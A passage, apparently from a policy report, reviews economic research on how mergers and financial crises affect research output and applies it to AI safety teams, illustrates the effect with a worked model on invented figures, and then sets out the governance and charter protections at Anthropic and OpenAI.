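Researchers usually use citations to stand in for quality, but citations have problems too. OpenAI's generative AI papers averaged 278 citations each in Strauss and colleagues' data, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind's. Their total of 17,709 citations for OpenAI left out roughly 13,000 citations of its paper on training models to follow instructions, which would have raised the total by almost three-quarters. Patents, which researchers often use to study mergers in other industries, would miss most work that a lab publishes without trying to own it.

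Some safety research should stay secret. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper explaining how a company blocks attacks on its models could help people get around those defences. Other techniques make a model both safer and more capable, so publishing them could help competitors or foreign governments. A lab that publishes less after a takeover might therefore have become more careful about what it releases.

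Security is a poor reason to hide that a rival's model performs better, however. A company with a good reason for secrecy can still show the full results to government testers or outside auditors under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, commercial motives become a more likely explanation.

### No series covers a takeover

None of these counts covers a safety-focused lab both before and after a takeover. The conference data begin five years after Google bought DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues cover the period around DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in April 2023, but they counted only DeepMind before the merger and the combined lab afterwards, so any rise could come just from adding Google Brain's researchers.

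The transparency index included Inflection in 2023, a few months before Microsoft hired nearly all of the lab's staff. The 2025 edition covers 13 companies but not Inflection. Labs can drop out of an index like this after being absorbed, when their results would be most useful.

xAI's grades from the Future of Life Institute are the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts lowered xAI's overall grade to F in July 2026, from D in the previous winter's edition. SpaceX bought the company between the two editions. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, but xAI's safety work already seemed weak before the purchase, and the grade covers far more than research.

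A useful series would need to cover papers from at least two or three years both before and after a sale, and should include blog posts and system cards. It would need to track the lab's researchers by name, so that work they published at a new employer was not counted as lost. It would record when they finished each paper as well as when it appeared, and use one definition of safety throughout. It would also need yearly headcounts, and similar figures for labs that ran short of money but were not sold.

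The conference study's data and code are public, so someone could start such a record for Anthropic and OpenAI now. A list of the papers that managers refused to release would be the hardest part to obtain.

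## Statistical studies of mergers and research

Economists have studied how mergers affect research at thousands of companies, mainly in medicine, manufacturing and technology. Many studies find that research shrinks or becomes less original after a merger, though some find the opposite. None covers AI safety research, so the results are useful only where the same causes would exist at an AI lab.

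### How economists isolate a merger's effect

The usual method, called difference-in-differences, works like the earlier comparison of three labs that lost safety staff:

effect of merger = (merged after − merged before) − (unmerged after − unmerged before)

Suppose a firm files 20 patents a year before a merger and 12 a year afterwards, while a similar unmerged firm goes from 30 to 27. The merged firm's filings fell by 8 and the unmerged firm's by 3, so the merger's estimated effect is (12 − 20) − (27 − 30) = −5 patents a year.

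The method assumes that the two firms would have changed by the same amount without the merger, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the deal.

It is hard to find suitable unmerged firms for comparison, because companies that merge are unusual. *M&A and R&D* (Szücs, 2011) reports that the average merging firm spent over 20 times as much on research as the average firm in the data. Economists often deal with this by matching. They estimate each firm's probability of merging from its size, profits and research spending, then pair each merging firm with an unmerged one that had a similar probability. But matching can only account for characteristics in the data. If a lab's founders sell because they privately know that their best idea has failed, an unmerged lab with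 identical accounts may have much better prospects.

Another approach compares firms that merged with firms whose deals collapsed, since both groups had attracted a buyer. The collapse must be unrelated to the firm's research. A merger that the 1987 stock market crash prevented would qualify, but one that the buyer abandoned after inspecting the laboratory would not.

Researchers can also compare acquired projects that compete with the buyer's products to acquired projects that don't. Both groups changed owners, so the comparison isolates the effect of competing with the buyer.

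### Less original research after a merger

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared firms that completed friendly mergers with firms whose mergers failed. He read news reports on each failed merger and kept only the deals that collapsed for reasons unrelated to research. He measured novelty by the average number of times later patent applications cited a firm's patents.

Novelty, measured by citations per patent, fell by about 60% at the acquired firms relative to firms whose planned mergers were never completed. The fall occurred in diversifying mergers, where the buyer was in a different line of business, but not in mergers between firms in the same line.

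The decline occurred mainly because inventors who stayed produced less influential work, with the average inventor's impact falling by more than half. Inventors left at similar rates after completed and failed mergers, so the loss of the best inventors does not explain most of the decline.

Seru attributes this to how large companies allocate money. Researchers know far more about a novel project than headquarters does, and may exaggerate its prospects when competing with other divisions for funds. Senior managers know this, so they hesitate to back such projects. Consistent with this explanation, novelty fell further at companies that already moved money actively between divisions. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also finds that companies with more novel research tend to leave control of research budgets to their divisions.

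Koh, Wang and You (2020) made a similar comparison with withdrawn mergers and also found that acquired firms became less innovative, but that research productivity increased after mergers. A buyer might, for example, move the best projects to its own laboratories and get more from its total research budget while the acquired laboratory declines. That would be good for the buyer's shareholders but bad for people who wanted the laboratory to continue its original programme.

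### Drug projects that compete with the buyer's own

A company can also buy a competitor's project to stop it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, then did not develop it.

To find out how common this is, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies. Other companies bought 22% of the projects. About a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's own work, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition in the same biological way.

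Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other acquired projects to show signs of development in a given year. The estimates imply a yearly chance of roughly 13.4% for overlapping projects and 17.5% for the others, compared with an average of 19.9% across all projects. Before the acquisition, the two groups had similar development rates.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested more innocent explanations. The result held for companies with only one drug, so it does not seem to come from buyers keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest. Buyers also do not seem to have wanted the scientists more than the drug, since only 22% of the acquired inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. The projects showed no sign of failing before the sale.

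Development fell most where the buyer had few competitors and its own drug's patent had many years left, which is where a new drug would have cost it the most. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify American regulators. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, so more than nine in ten had some other purpose, even in an industry where the motive is strong.

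Mergers can also affect research at companies that take no part in them. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared European drug companies involved in mergers, and their rivals, with similar companies unaffected by mergers. Over the four years after a merger, patenting fell by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their rivals. The fall was mostly in fields where the companies had all held patents before the merger.

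The rivals' decline matters because matching a merged firm with one of its own competitors would understate the damage. In the invented example above, if the merger caused the unmerged firm to lose its three patents, the true effect would be −8, not −5.

*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review for the European Commission, concludes that most studies of mergers between competitors find large negative effects on innovation. It also describes a study of hard-disk makers that found more innovation after the industry shrank from five firms to three, although the results varied between firms.

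### Research spending

Szücs studied the research budgets of 265 buyers and 133 acquired firms from mergers between 1990 and 2009. The firms came from 25 countries and many industries. He matched each group with unmerged firms in three ways and followed them for up to six years.

Growth in research spending dropped sharply at the acquired firms in each of the first five years after the merger. These firms had spent almost 13% of their sales on research before it. Four to six years afterwards, that share was 6% to 7% lower than at the matched firms. Szücs used logarithms, so the fall is proportional, and a firm that had spent 13% of its sales on research would spend about 12%.

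The share also fell at the buyers, by almost 5% after six years. In his 2011 working paper, Szücs took this as a sign that the buyers had less reason to innovate. In the published version, Szücs (2014), he attributes it to a sharp rise in sales. If a company spends $8 million on research and its sales rise from $100 million to $125 million, the share falls from 8% to 6.4% without any cut in research spending. The share of an AI company's employees who work on safety could similarly fall after a merger just because the new owner has a large sales force.

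These results probably miss the worst cases. Szücs could follow an acquired firm only if it kept publishing accounts, so firms that their buyers closed or fully absorbed dropped out of the data.

### What happens to the researchers

Several studies follow inventors instead of firms. Kapoor and Lim (2007) found that semiconductor inventors at acquired firms became less productive than inventors at firms that had not been acquired. In biotechnology, Verginer (2022) found that older inventors, and those whose expertise matched the buyer's existing research, tended to stay more productive after an acquisition.

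J. Daniel Kim used US census records to study acquired technology start-ups and found that 33% of their workers left within a year, compared with 12% of the buyers' regular hires.

Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025), in *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, examined 1,190 start-up purchases by eight large technology companies. They found usable employment histories, mostly from LinkedIn, for 487 of the start-ups. For five of the buyers, the table gives the share of acquired employees who still worked there.

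| Buyer | After three years | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 39% | 32% |
| Apple | 53% | 47% |
| Facebook | 44% | 32% |
| Google | 42% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 43% | 32% |

Ederer and colleagues give several averages for the share of acquired start-up employees who had left after three years, from about 50% to more than 60%. The buyers' own employees with similar lengths of service left less than half as often. Seru, by contrast, found that inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went through. Start-up employees may be more mobile than inventors at established companies, and many may have joined because they wanted to work somewhere small.

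A merger can also leave researchers with fewer potential employers. *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) covers about 3,300 mergers between American firms from 2005 to 2017, with 21,500 inventors at the acquired firms. It focuses on inventors in fields where few employers were competing for their skills and the merger would reduce that number further. At the acquired firms, these inventors produced 0.13 fewer patents a year than their less affected colleagues, a drop of 20% relative to the average. Five years after the merger, their earnings had fallen by 10%, compared with 4% for the colleagues, and they had become less likely to leave.

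He and Xue argue that inventors put less effort into new ideas when no other employer can bid for them. They found no similar effect after failed mergers, which supports this explanation.

### Mergers that helped research

Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas (2012) found that Spanish manufacturers innovated more after foreign multinationals bought them. The multinationals tended to choose firms that were already productive, so a simple comparison would have made foreign ownership look better than it was. The researchers still found an increase in innovation after adjusting for this.

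Haucap and Stiebale explain the result through access to new markets. A foreign parent that can sell more of a subsidiary's products gives the subsidiary a reason to do more research, even if the parent is no better at research itself. Suppose an improvement costs $1 million to develop and earns an extra $1 on every item sold. A firm that sells 500,000 items would lose $500,000 on the improvement, but it would make a $4 million profit if a foreign parent could sell five million.

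Szücs cites a similar study of 123 French firms bought by foreign companies, whose research budgets had risen significantly three years after the purchase. He also cites a study of 2,624 buyers in high-tech industries, where research spending fell relative to sales in the first year but had recovered by the third, so measuring only the first year would have made a temporary disruption look like a permanent loss.

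Bena and Li (2014) found that firms were more likely to merge if their patents overlapped, and that buyers that already had technological links with the firms they bought went on to produce more patents. They measured overlap in knowledge, which can exist between companies whose products do not compete, whereas *Killer Acquisitions* measured overlap between competing drugs.

The research benefits of a merger seem to depend on researchers from the two companies working together. Chen, Hsu and Zvilichovsky (2020), in *Inventor Commingling and Innovation in Technology Startup Mergers & Acquisitions*, found that patents and citations increased after mergers at firms that formed more joint teams of inventors. Li and Wang (2023), in *Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, studied such teams from 1976 to 2019 and linked them with unusually original patents. But managers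 may form joint teams where they already expect good results, so these studies don't prove that putting any two groups together would help.

Phillips and Zhdanov (2013) argued that small firms do more research when they expect a larger company to buy them if the research succeeds. Large companies can save money by letting small firms try many ideas and then buying the successful ones. On this view, a study that covers only the period after mergers misses one of the main benefits of mergers, because some of the acquired research might never have been done without the hope of a sale.

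Ederer and colleagues also report that, after the purchase, patents acquired in technology deals received about 1.1 more citations per year than comparable patents did, a large increase when the average patent in the data received only 0.8. Other companies made many of these citations, so the buyers had not just hidden the technology. The increase was smaller when more of the start-up's employees stayed, which suggests that people who left took useful knowledge to other firms.

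The evidence on the wider field was weaker. Patenting rose most in technologies where large companies made several purchases, but did not change significantly where they made only one. The buyers may have been following promising technologies rather than causing their growth.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies cover different kinds of merger. For example, in a small study of 31 mergers that Szücs cites, research increased when the companies' technologies complemented each other and decreased when they were substitutes. *Ideas, Inventors, and Deals*, Bena's review of this research, attributes the varied outcomes to buyers and sellers choosing each other and to innovation having many parts, which do not necessarily change together.

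### Applying the results to safety research

Most safety research produces no patents, and much of it never becomes part of a product, so Seru's explanation is more relevant to it than his measurements. Headquarters can judge a new chatbot by its sales, but it has to rely largely on the researchers' judgement that a method for detecting deception in future models is promising. If money is short, headquarters may prefer work whose value it can check. Seru's results also suggest that the type of buyer matters. The rocket company SpaceX was diversifying when it bought xAI, whereas one AI developer buying another would be more like the mergers in which Seru found no fall in novelty.

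Guadalupe and colleagues' findings are less relevant to this kind of research because it has no product. A parent company with a billion users has a good reason to pay for better filters against dangerous requests, because it can use them everywhere. It gains much less from research into a danger that its models do not yet pose. Phillips and Zhdanov's argument applies mainly to firms that sell safety testing or security tools. Investors might fund more of these firms if they expected AI developers to buy them, but in a financial crisis they would expect lower prices and have less reason to invest.

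The studies of overlap are relevant because a buyer might already have its own safety team. The profit motive in the drug studies would mostly be absent, since a second team testing whether models can help with biological weapons takes no sales from the first. But the buyer could save money by keeping only one team. Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala found in *Postmerger Restructuring and the Boundaries of the Firm* that buyers sold 27% of the plants they acquired and closed another 19% within three years. A company that reorganises factories this quickly would probably reorganise two similar research teams too.

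Closing one of two safety teams would remove the kind of redundancy that David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, recommended, and nobody would know which dangers the closed team would have caught. Overlap could help individual researchers, however, since Verginer's results suggest that people whose expertise fits the buyer's work are the most likely to remain productive.

After a merger, safety researchers' work may become more useful to their new employer but less useful to other developers. Bena, Erel and colleagues, in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the text of inventors' patents before and after mergers. The patents of acquired inventors became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's inventors. Safety researchers might similarly turn from methods that work on any AI model to methods designed for their new employer's models.

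Safety research can also delay a release, and the killer acquisition argument is strongest in this case. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, an owner has less reason to continue a project if its success would reduce the owner's existing profits. A safety test that finds a serious problem can reduce profits in this way. Suppose a new model would bring a small lab an extra $1 million a day and a large buyer $20 million. A two-week delay would cost the lab $14 million and the buyer $280 million, so the buyer has a stronger financial reason to avoid tests that might cause a delay.

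A large company also has more to lose from a disaster, but as with SpaceX's legal costs, this mainly gives it a reason to keep tests for harms that would soon lead to lawsuits. A company would rarely need to buy a lab to stop its safety research, because an independent lab's tests usually delay only that lab's own models. It is more likely to buy a lab for its models or engineers and then find the lab's safety work inconvenient.

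The findings on departures apply most directly to safety teams because they do not depend on patents or products. If an acquired lab had 100 safety staff and followed the pattern in Ederer and colleagues' data, 50 to 60 would leave within three years. Fewer than half as many would leave at the departure rate of the buyer's own employees. Safety researchers might leave even faster if they had joined for the lab's mission and did not trust its new owner.

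In a general crisis, though, researchers might not find another job. Only a few companies give outside researchers or new recruits access to the most advanced models, and a merger between two of them would remove one possible employer. Results from He and Xue suggest that the remaining researchers would have less bargaining power. A low departure rate would be weak evidence that researchers were satisfied, because people may stay in a job they dislike when nobody else is hiring.

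None of the main results comes from firms that were running out of money. Szücs's acquired firms were less profitable than average, but they were large companies with substantial research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that the overlapping drug projects had been failing before the sale. Seru's comparison firms survived after their mergers fell through, whereas a lab that lost its only buyer might close. If the lab would otherwise close, a merger could still preserve some of its research, even if that research became 60% less novel. The lab's researchers might do better work elsewhere, but only if another employer or donor could pay for it.

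## Research in financial crises and inside large parents

In a general crisis, a rich parent company might be the only organization able to pay for research whose results may be many years away. But even a parent that can afford this research may decide to stop it.

### Inventors in the Great Depression

Before the 1930s, most American inventors worked for themselves. They paid for their projects with savings or money from rich people nearby, while established companies paid for research mostly out of their own income.

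*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) examines what happened to both groups when the banking system failed. It compares counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with counties in the same state where none did. Independent inventors in the two sets of counties had followed similar trends before the crisis. The table shows how patents changed in the counties with bank suspensions, relative to the others, in the 1930s and 1940s.

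| Who filed the patents | Relative change |
| --- | --- |
| Independent inventors | −13% |
| Companies with no earlier patents | −3% |
| Small established companies | No measurable change |
| Large established companies | +6% |

The gap in independent patenting lasted for 70 years. Lack of money seems to have caused it, because counties where land prices fell furthest had a similar drop, while counties with high unemployment or falling retail sales did not. The drop was more than twice as large for young inventors working alone as for older ones. Inside large companies, young inventors gained the most.

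Some independent inventors moved to companies. Babina and colleagues followed about 5,300 people who had mainly worked independently in the 1920s and were still filing patents in the 1930s. Those in the worse-hit places were about two percentage points more likely to have switched to working mainly for a company. The effect is small, and the sample leaves out everyone who gave up inventing.

National totals also suggest that companies took over only a minority of the lost work. Independent inventors filed about 94,000 fewer patents in the 1930s than in the 1920s, while companies filed about 16,000 more, or roughly one for every six lost.

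The lost patents were mostly unimportant. Harder-hit counties produced fewer independent patents, but those patents received about as many citations in total as before. Investors with little money left may have picked the better projects. One version of the analysis also found some loss among the most-cited patents.

Like these inventors, small safety groups depend on a few rich people, as the collapse of FTX showed. But investors in the 1930s had a reason to look for good inventions, because they could hope to profit from them. Funders of long-horizon safety research can rarely expect a profit, so even the best research might lose its funding in a crisis. Companies also hired inventors to make things they could sell. A safety researcher who took a job at a large company during a crisis might have to work on something else.

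Being done inside a company did not always protect research. Nanda and Nicholas found in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* that bank distress reduced the amount and quality of innovation at companies, particularly those with research operations in capital-intensive industries. The national damage was limited because many research-intensive companies were in places with healthier banks or in less capital-intensive industries. AI development needs a great deal of capital, so a parent that borrows heavily to build data centres would protect research less than one that pays for them from its profits.

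### Research budgets in later downturns

In theory, a recession is a good time for research because a company loses fewer sales by moving engineers from filling orders to developing new products. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues tested this on 13,000 French companies from 1994 to 2004 in *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012). Companies that could borrow freely invested more in research when business was bad, while those that had trouble borrowing invested less.

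Companies with the tightest credit cut research investment sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in good times. For example, a company might cut its research budget from $100 million to $70 million in a recession and raise it only to $85 million in the recovery. Each new downturn would leave it further behind a competitor with easy credit.

The link between credit and research appeared only in industries that relied heavily on outside finance or had few physical assets to offer as collateral. A small AI lab that rents its computers and depends on investors' money fits both descriptions. But the French data cover ordinary recessions, not a financial collapse, when even large companies may be unable to borrow.

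Duval, Hong and Timmer (2020) studied the 2008 crisis. Companies that entered it with weak finances had slower productivity growth afterwards than companies with strong finances. They also cut back more on intangible assets, which include research.

Researchers' personal financial losses can also affect their work. Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend (2021) compared inventors who worked for the same company and lived in the same metropolitan area but whose homes lost different amounts of value in that crisis. The inventors who lost more became less productive. Staff whose shares in a failed lab had become worthless might also become less productive, even after a rich buyer had secured their salaries.

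### The decline of corporate science

Rich companies have also cut long-term research when they were under no financial pressure. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi followed 4,068 American listed companies from 1980 to 2006. They counted 452,297 scientific articles with at least one author employed by these companies, and estimated how much value stock market investors and acquirers placed on scientific research and on patents.

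Publications per company fell by about 20% per decade, according to *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019). At that rate, a company that published 100 papers in 1980 would have published about 56 in 2006. Established companies' output in leading journals fell even faster, by more than 30% per decade. Part of the overall fall came from new companies that published little or nothing, but companies with long-standing research programmes also published less.

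Over the same period, investors came to value scientific research less but continued to value patents about as highly as before. Companies still wanted inventions but had become less willing to pay for the science behind them.

Government figures on spending, which do not depend on what companies publish, show a trend similar to the fall in publications. Basic and applied research fell from 28% of American companies' research and development spending in 1985 to 21% in 2009. The rest went on development, which turns existing knowledge into products. The fall in publications was therefore probably not just a result of companies becoming more secretive, as some of Google DeepMind's researchers say their lab has. Science also remained as useful, since new patents relied on it as much as before and the science they used was no older.

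Arora and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies gained less from doing science themselves. Universities and start-ups had begun to sell more inventions, so a large company could wait for others to make a discovery and then buy it. Competitors could also profit from what a company's scientists found. For example, Xerox's PARC laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

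Investors could also be hostile to basic science. Two IBM scientists won the 1986 Nobel Prize in physics for a microscope that can show individual atoms. A former head of research at IBM told Arora and colleagues that the company had played down the discovery to investors for fear that its share price would fall. In 2016, DuPont closed its central laboratory, which in the 1960s had published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined.

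Long-horizon safety research has some of the same weaknesses. Competitors can use the results for free once a lab publishes them, and a parent company might expect universities and non-profits to do the work anyway. If several parents reasoned this way during a crisis, they could all cut the research while the non-profits were losing donors.

### How Bell could afford its laboratories

Bell Laboratories is the best-known example of a parent company that paid for long-term research. It belonged to the Bell System, the telephone monopoly run by AT&T, and its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell. Its work has won nine Nobel Prizes. Secure profits, a use for the results, and legal pressure helped make this research possible.

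The profits came from Bell's dominance of the telephone market. In the early 1970s, Bell provided more than 85% of local telephone services and made 82% of the country's telephone equipment (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022, *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*). It could plan decades ahead because its customers had almost no alternative.

Bell could also use much of what its scientists discovered, because it built and ran the network itself. General Electric opened its research laboratory in 1900 for a similar reason, after German chemists developed lamps that threatened its light bulbs. Within 13 years the laboratory had produced longer-lasting tungsten filaments and the gas-filled bulb.

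Legal pressure affected research less directly. Arora and colleagues list the threat of antitrust cases among the reasons General Electric and DuPont began doing their own research. A company that risks prosecution for buying its competitors has more reason to grow by inventing. The settlement of an earlier antitrust case kept Bell out of businesses other than telecommunications and made it license its existing patents for free. Bell therefore had fewer other ways to invest its profits, and outsiders could build on its inventions.

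Even so, Bell did not use everything its scientists invented. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought customers might use the telephone less if they feared being recorded. A parent company could treat safety research the same way, paying for a test and then ignoring a result that might put customers off.

An AI company that bought a lab in a crisis might meet only some of these conditions. Google had secure profits when it covered DeepMind's losses, but a general crisis could reduce such profits. The buyer would also have little immediate use for research on systems that do not exist yet. Laws that require safety testing could create legal pressure, but they would mainly protect the kinds of testing they name.

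### After the Bell break-up

The American government sued AT&T in 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect competitors' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks. Under a settlement announced in 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984. It kept most of Bell Laboratories, but many people feared the laboratories would lose funding and turn to short-term work.

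Watzinger and Schnitzer compared fields in which Bell had held at least five recent patents with closely related fields in which it had not. After the settlement, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict (margin of error 7% to 31%). The increase, about 1,065 patents a year, came from companies other than Bell, mostly ones that already had patents. This suggests that capable competitors had been waiting for access to the market.

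A weighted average of patenting at IBM, Kodak and General Electric, with weights chosen to match Bell's earlier patenting, gives an estimate of what Bell's patenting would have been if it had not been broken up. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, or 24% fewer, but about 16 more a year that ranked among the most cited tenth in their field. The laboratories seem to have dropped weaker projects and kept the stronger ones.

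Inventors also explored a wider range of ideas. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent grew by 7% to 9% relative to the comparison fields. The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil had a similar result, with oil-related patents rising by about 15%.

These findings weaken the claim that important research needs a giant owner, but they cover only the years up to 1990. AT&T moved Bell Laboratories into a new company, Lucent, in 1996, so the study doesn't show how the laboratories' long-term science fared under later owners. Patents are also a poor measure of basic science.

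More importantly, the companies that replaced Bell's lost work could sell telephone equipment, but an AI lab's competitors would gain no customers by repeating the research of a safety team that disappeared. They might repeat it if the law required it or donors paid for it, but the telephone market is not evidence that they would do so otherwise.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show how rich a parent must be to make up for caring less about safety:

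safety output = budget × share spent on safety × chance that the work survives and is acted on

All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose an independent lab spends $1 billion a year, 20% of it on safety, and the work has a 60% chance of surviving and changing what the company does. Its safety output is $120 million a year. A parent spends only 4% of its AI budget on safety, and the chance is 30%. To match the lab, the parent needs a budget ten times as large:

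(20% ÷ 4%) × (60% ÷ 30%) = 5 × 2 = 10

This comparison overstates what the takeover adds, because it counts safety work that the parent was already doing. If the parent spent $10 billion a year and already gave 3% to safety, buying the lab would add only one percentage point, or $100 million. With a 30% chance of success, the added output is $30 million. The parent would need a budget of $40 billion, 40 times the lab's, for that one point to replace everything the lab had done.

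A lab that has run out of money cannot carry on as before, however. The table compares its other possible futures.

| What happens to the lab | Yearly safety spending | Chance | Safety output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on as before | $200 million | 60% | $120 million |
| Survives alone on 30% of its budget | $60 million | 60% | $36 million |
| Joins the $10 billion parent | $100 million | 30% | $30 million |
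| Closes; other employers fund a quarter of the work | $50 million | 40% | $20 million |
| Closes; nobody continues the work | $0 | – | $0 |

With these figures, absorption is much worse than a healthy lab but better than closure. It is almost as good as a much smaller independent lab, and would be better if the chance rose from 30% to 40%. In a real crisis, it would therefore be most important to find out whether the lab could survive at a smaller size.

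A research project's chance of survival depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of being cancelled each year. A three-year project then has a 73% chance of reaching the end, and a ten-year project has a 35% chance. If a takeover doubles the yearly risk to 20%, those chances fall to 51% and 11%.

The model also leaves out that the parent has more users, which makes research on current products more valuable at the parent. This matters less for a method the lab would publish for everyone to use.

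### The cases for absorption and independence

The main argument for absorption is the parent's budget. The French companies with easy credit could invest in research during bad years, and large American companies kept inventing when independent inventors lost their backers. A parent can also offer computing power that no donor could afford. If the lab's safety work would otherwise stop, even a parent that spends a small share of its budget on safety and ignores much of the advice will get some safety work done.

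The case for independence rests on the share of its budget a lab spends on safety research and the chance that it keeps funding the work. American companies gave up science over decades in which many of them could easily have paid for it, so a large budget does little to protect research once managers stop valuing it. A lab founded to reduce the dangers of AI has a stronger reason to keep funding safety research. But OpenAI closed its Superalignment team even though it had no parent company, and a lab fighting for survival might put its remaining money into products.

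Absorption is easier to justify when the only alternative is closure, and harder if donors can rescue the safety team without rescuing the whole lab. If the team had the lab's 60% chance of success, $50 million a year from donors would produce the same $30 million of safety output as joining the $10 billion parent. An independent team's chance would probably be lower, because it would need access to other companies' most advanced models. Those companies could refuse, much as Bell, according to its competitors, kept their equipment off its network.

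## Company charters and bankruptcy law: what survives a forced sale

The mission guardians at Anthropic and OpenAI have legal powers that make it hard to buy either company against their wishes, but these powers mostly restrict shareholders. If either company could not pay its debts, its creditors and a bankruptcy judge would make many of the decisions, and the guardians' shares could become worthless or be canceled.

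### Who votes at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has five classes of share, and only Classes A and N carry a financial stake in it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |
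| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

thezvi adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share. Four founders could therefore win a general shareholder vote even if the other three and every public investor opposed them. The founders' 50.1% of general votes doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues new shares, so an investor who rescued the company by buying Class A shares would still hold less than half of those votes, however many shares they bought.

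Under Delaware law, a company's board must normally agree to a merger, and then holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. At Anthropic, the founders control the shareholder vote and the trust elects four of the seven directors. But those four are not all independent of the founders. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a paper by two Harvard legal scholars, they included Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, in April 2026. If she and her brother Dario both wanted a merger, they would need the support of only two more directors.

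The charter that Fried and Reiter examined, which predates the share listing, gave the trust no veto over mergers but entitled it to five days' notice of some major transactions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

A buyer could try to bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could hinder such an offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

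### If the founders leave or the trust loses its share

The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left, and the employees' Class E shares will expire with it. According to a Reuters report, *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This staggered board slows a hostile buyer because only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. The trust would still elect the majority, and thezvi expects it to run the company at that point, but thinks it looks more like a good general governance body than an AI safety body.

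A financial crisis could shift power from Anthropic's founders to its trust early. If a larger company hired most of the founders and researchers in a licence-and-hire deal, as Microsoft did at Inflection, the founders' votes would lapse. But Anthropic would also lose the people who could build its models, leaving the trust with much less to govern.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock ends up with someone who doesn't share its mission. According to the Reuters report, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit. This protection is much weaker than the trust's, because the new holder could choose a majority of the board, and those directors would have wide discretion over how much weight to give the public benefit.

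### OpenAI's promises to two states

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can veto certain major transactions, sales of important assets and changes to the company's public benefit. After the October 2025 reorganisation, the foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned 27%, and employees and other investors owned 47%.

The other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation. If votes matched ownership stakes, Microsoft alone could block a removal, because its 27% stake would give it 36% of the votes outside the Foundation (27 ÷ 74). The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think this power matters little.

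OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair must not sit on the board of the business.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted on these protections before agreeing not to oppose the reorganisation. They can intervene if OpenAI breaks the conditions, though Fried and Reiter doubt they would have the will, resources or political influence to do so effectively. Jesse Fried also told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made a share listing difficult. A company about to run out of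 money could make the same request and warn that it would collapse if they refused.

The safety committee's authority also depends on OpenAI keeping its models. If another company bought the models and released them itself, the committee could not stop the release unless the sale contract gave it that power.

### Directors' duties when money runs out

A company can give up public benefit status if its board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding votes, or more if the charter requires it, approve. At Anthropic, four founders could supply those votes, but they would also need a majority of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation could veto the change. A company can drop the status without a change of ownership, as xAI reportedly did before either of its mergers.

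The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gheewalla* (2007) that directors of a troubled but solvent company still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can sue the directors on its behalf. Directors may still try to save the business, and they have no general duty to close it so that creditors can be paid sooner.

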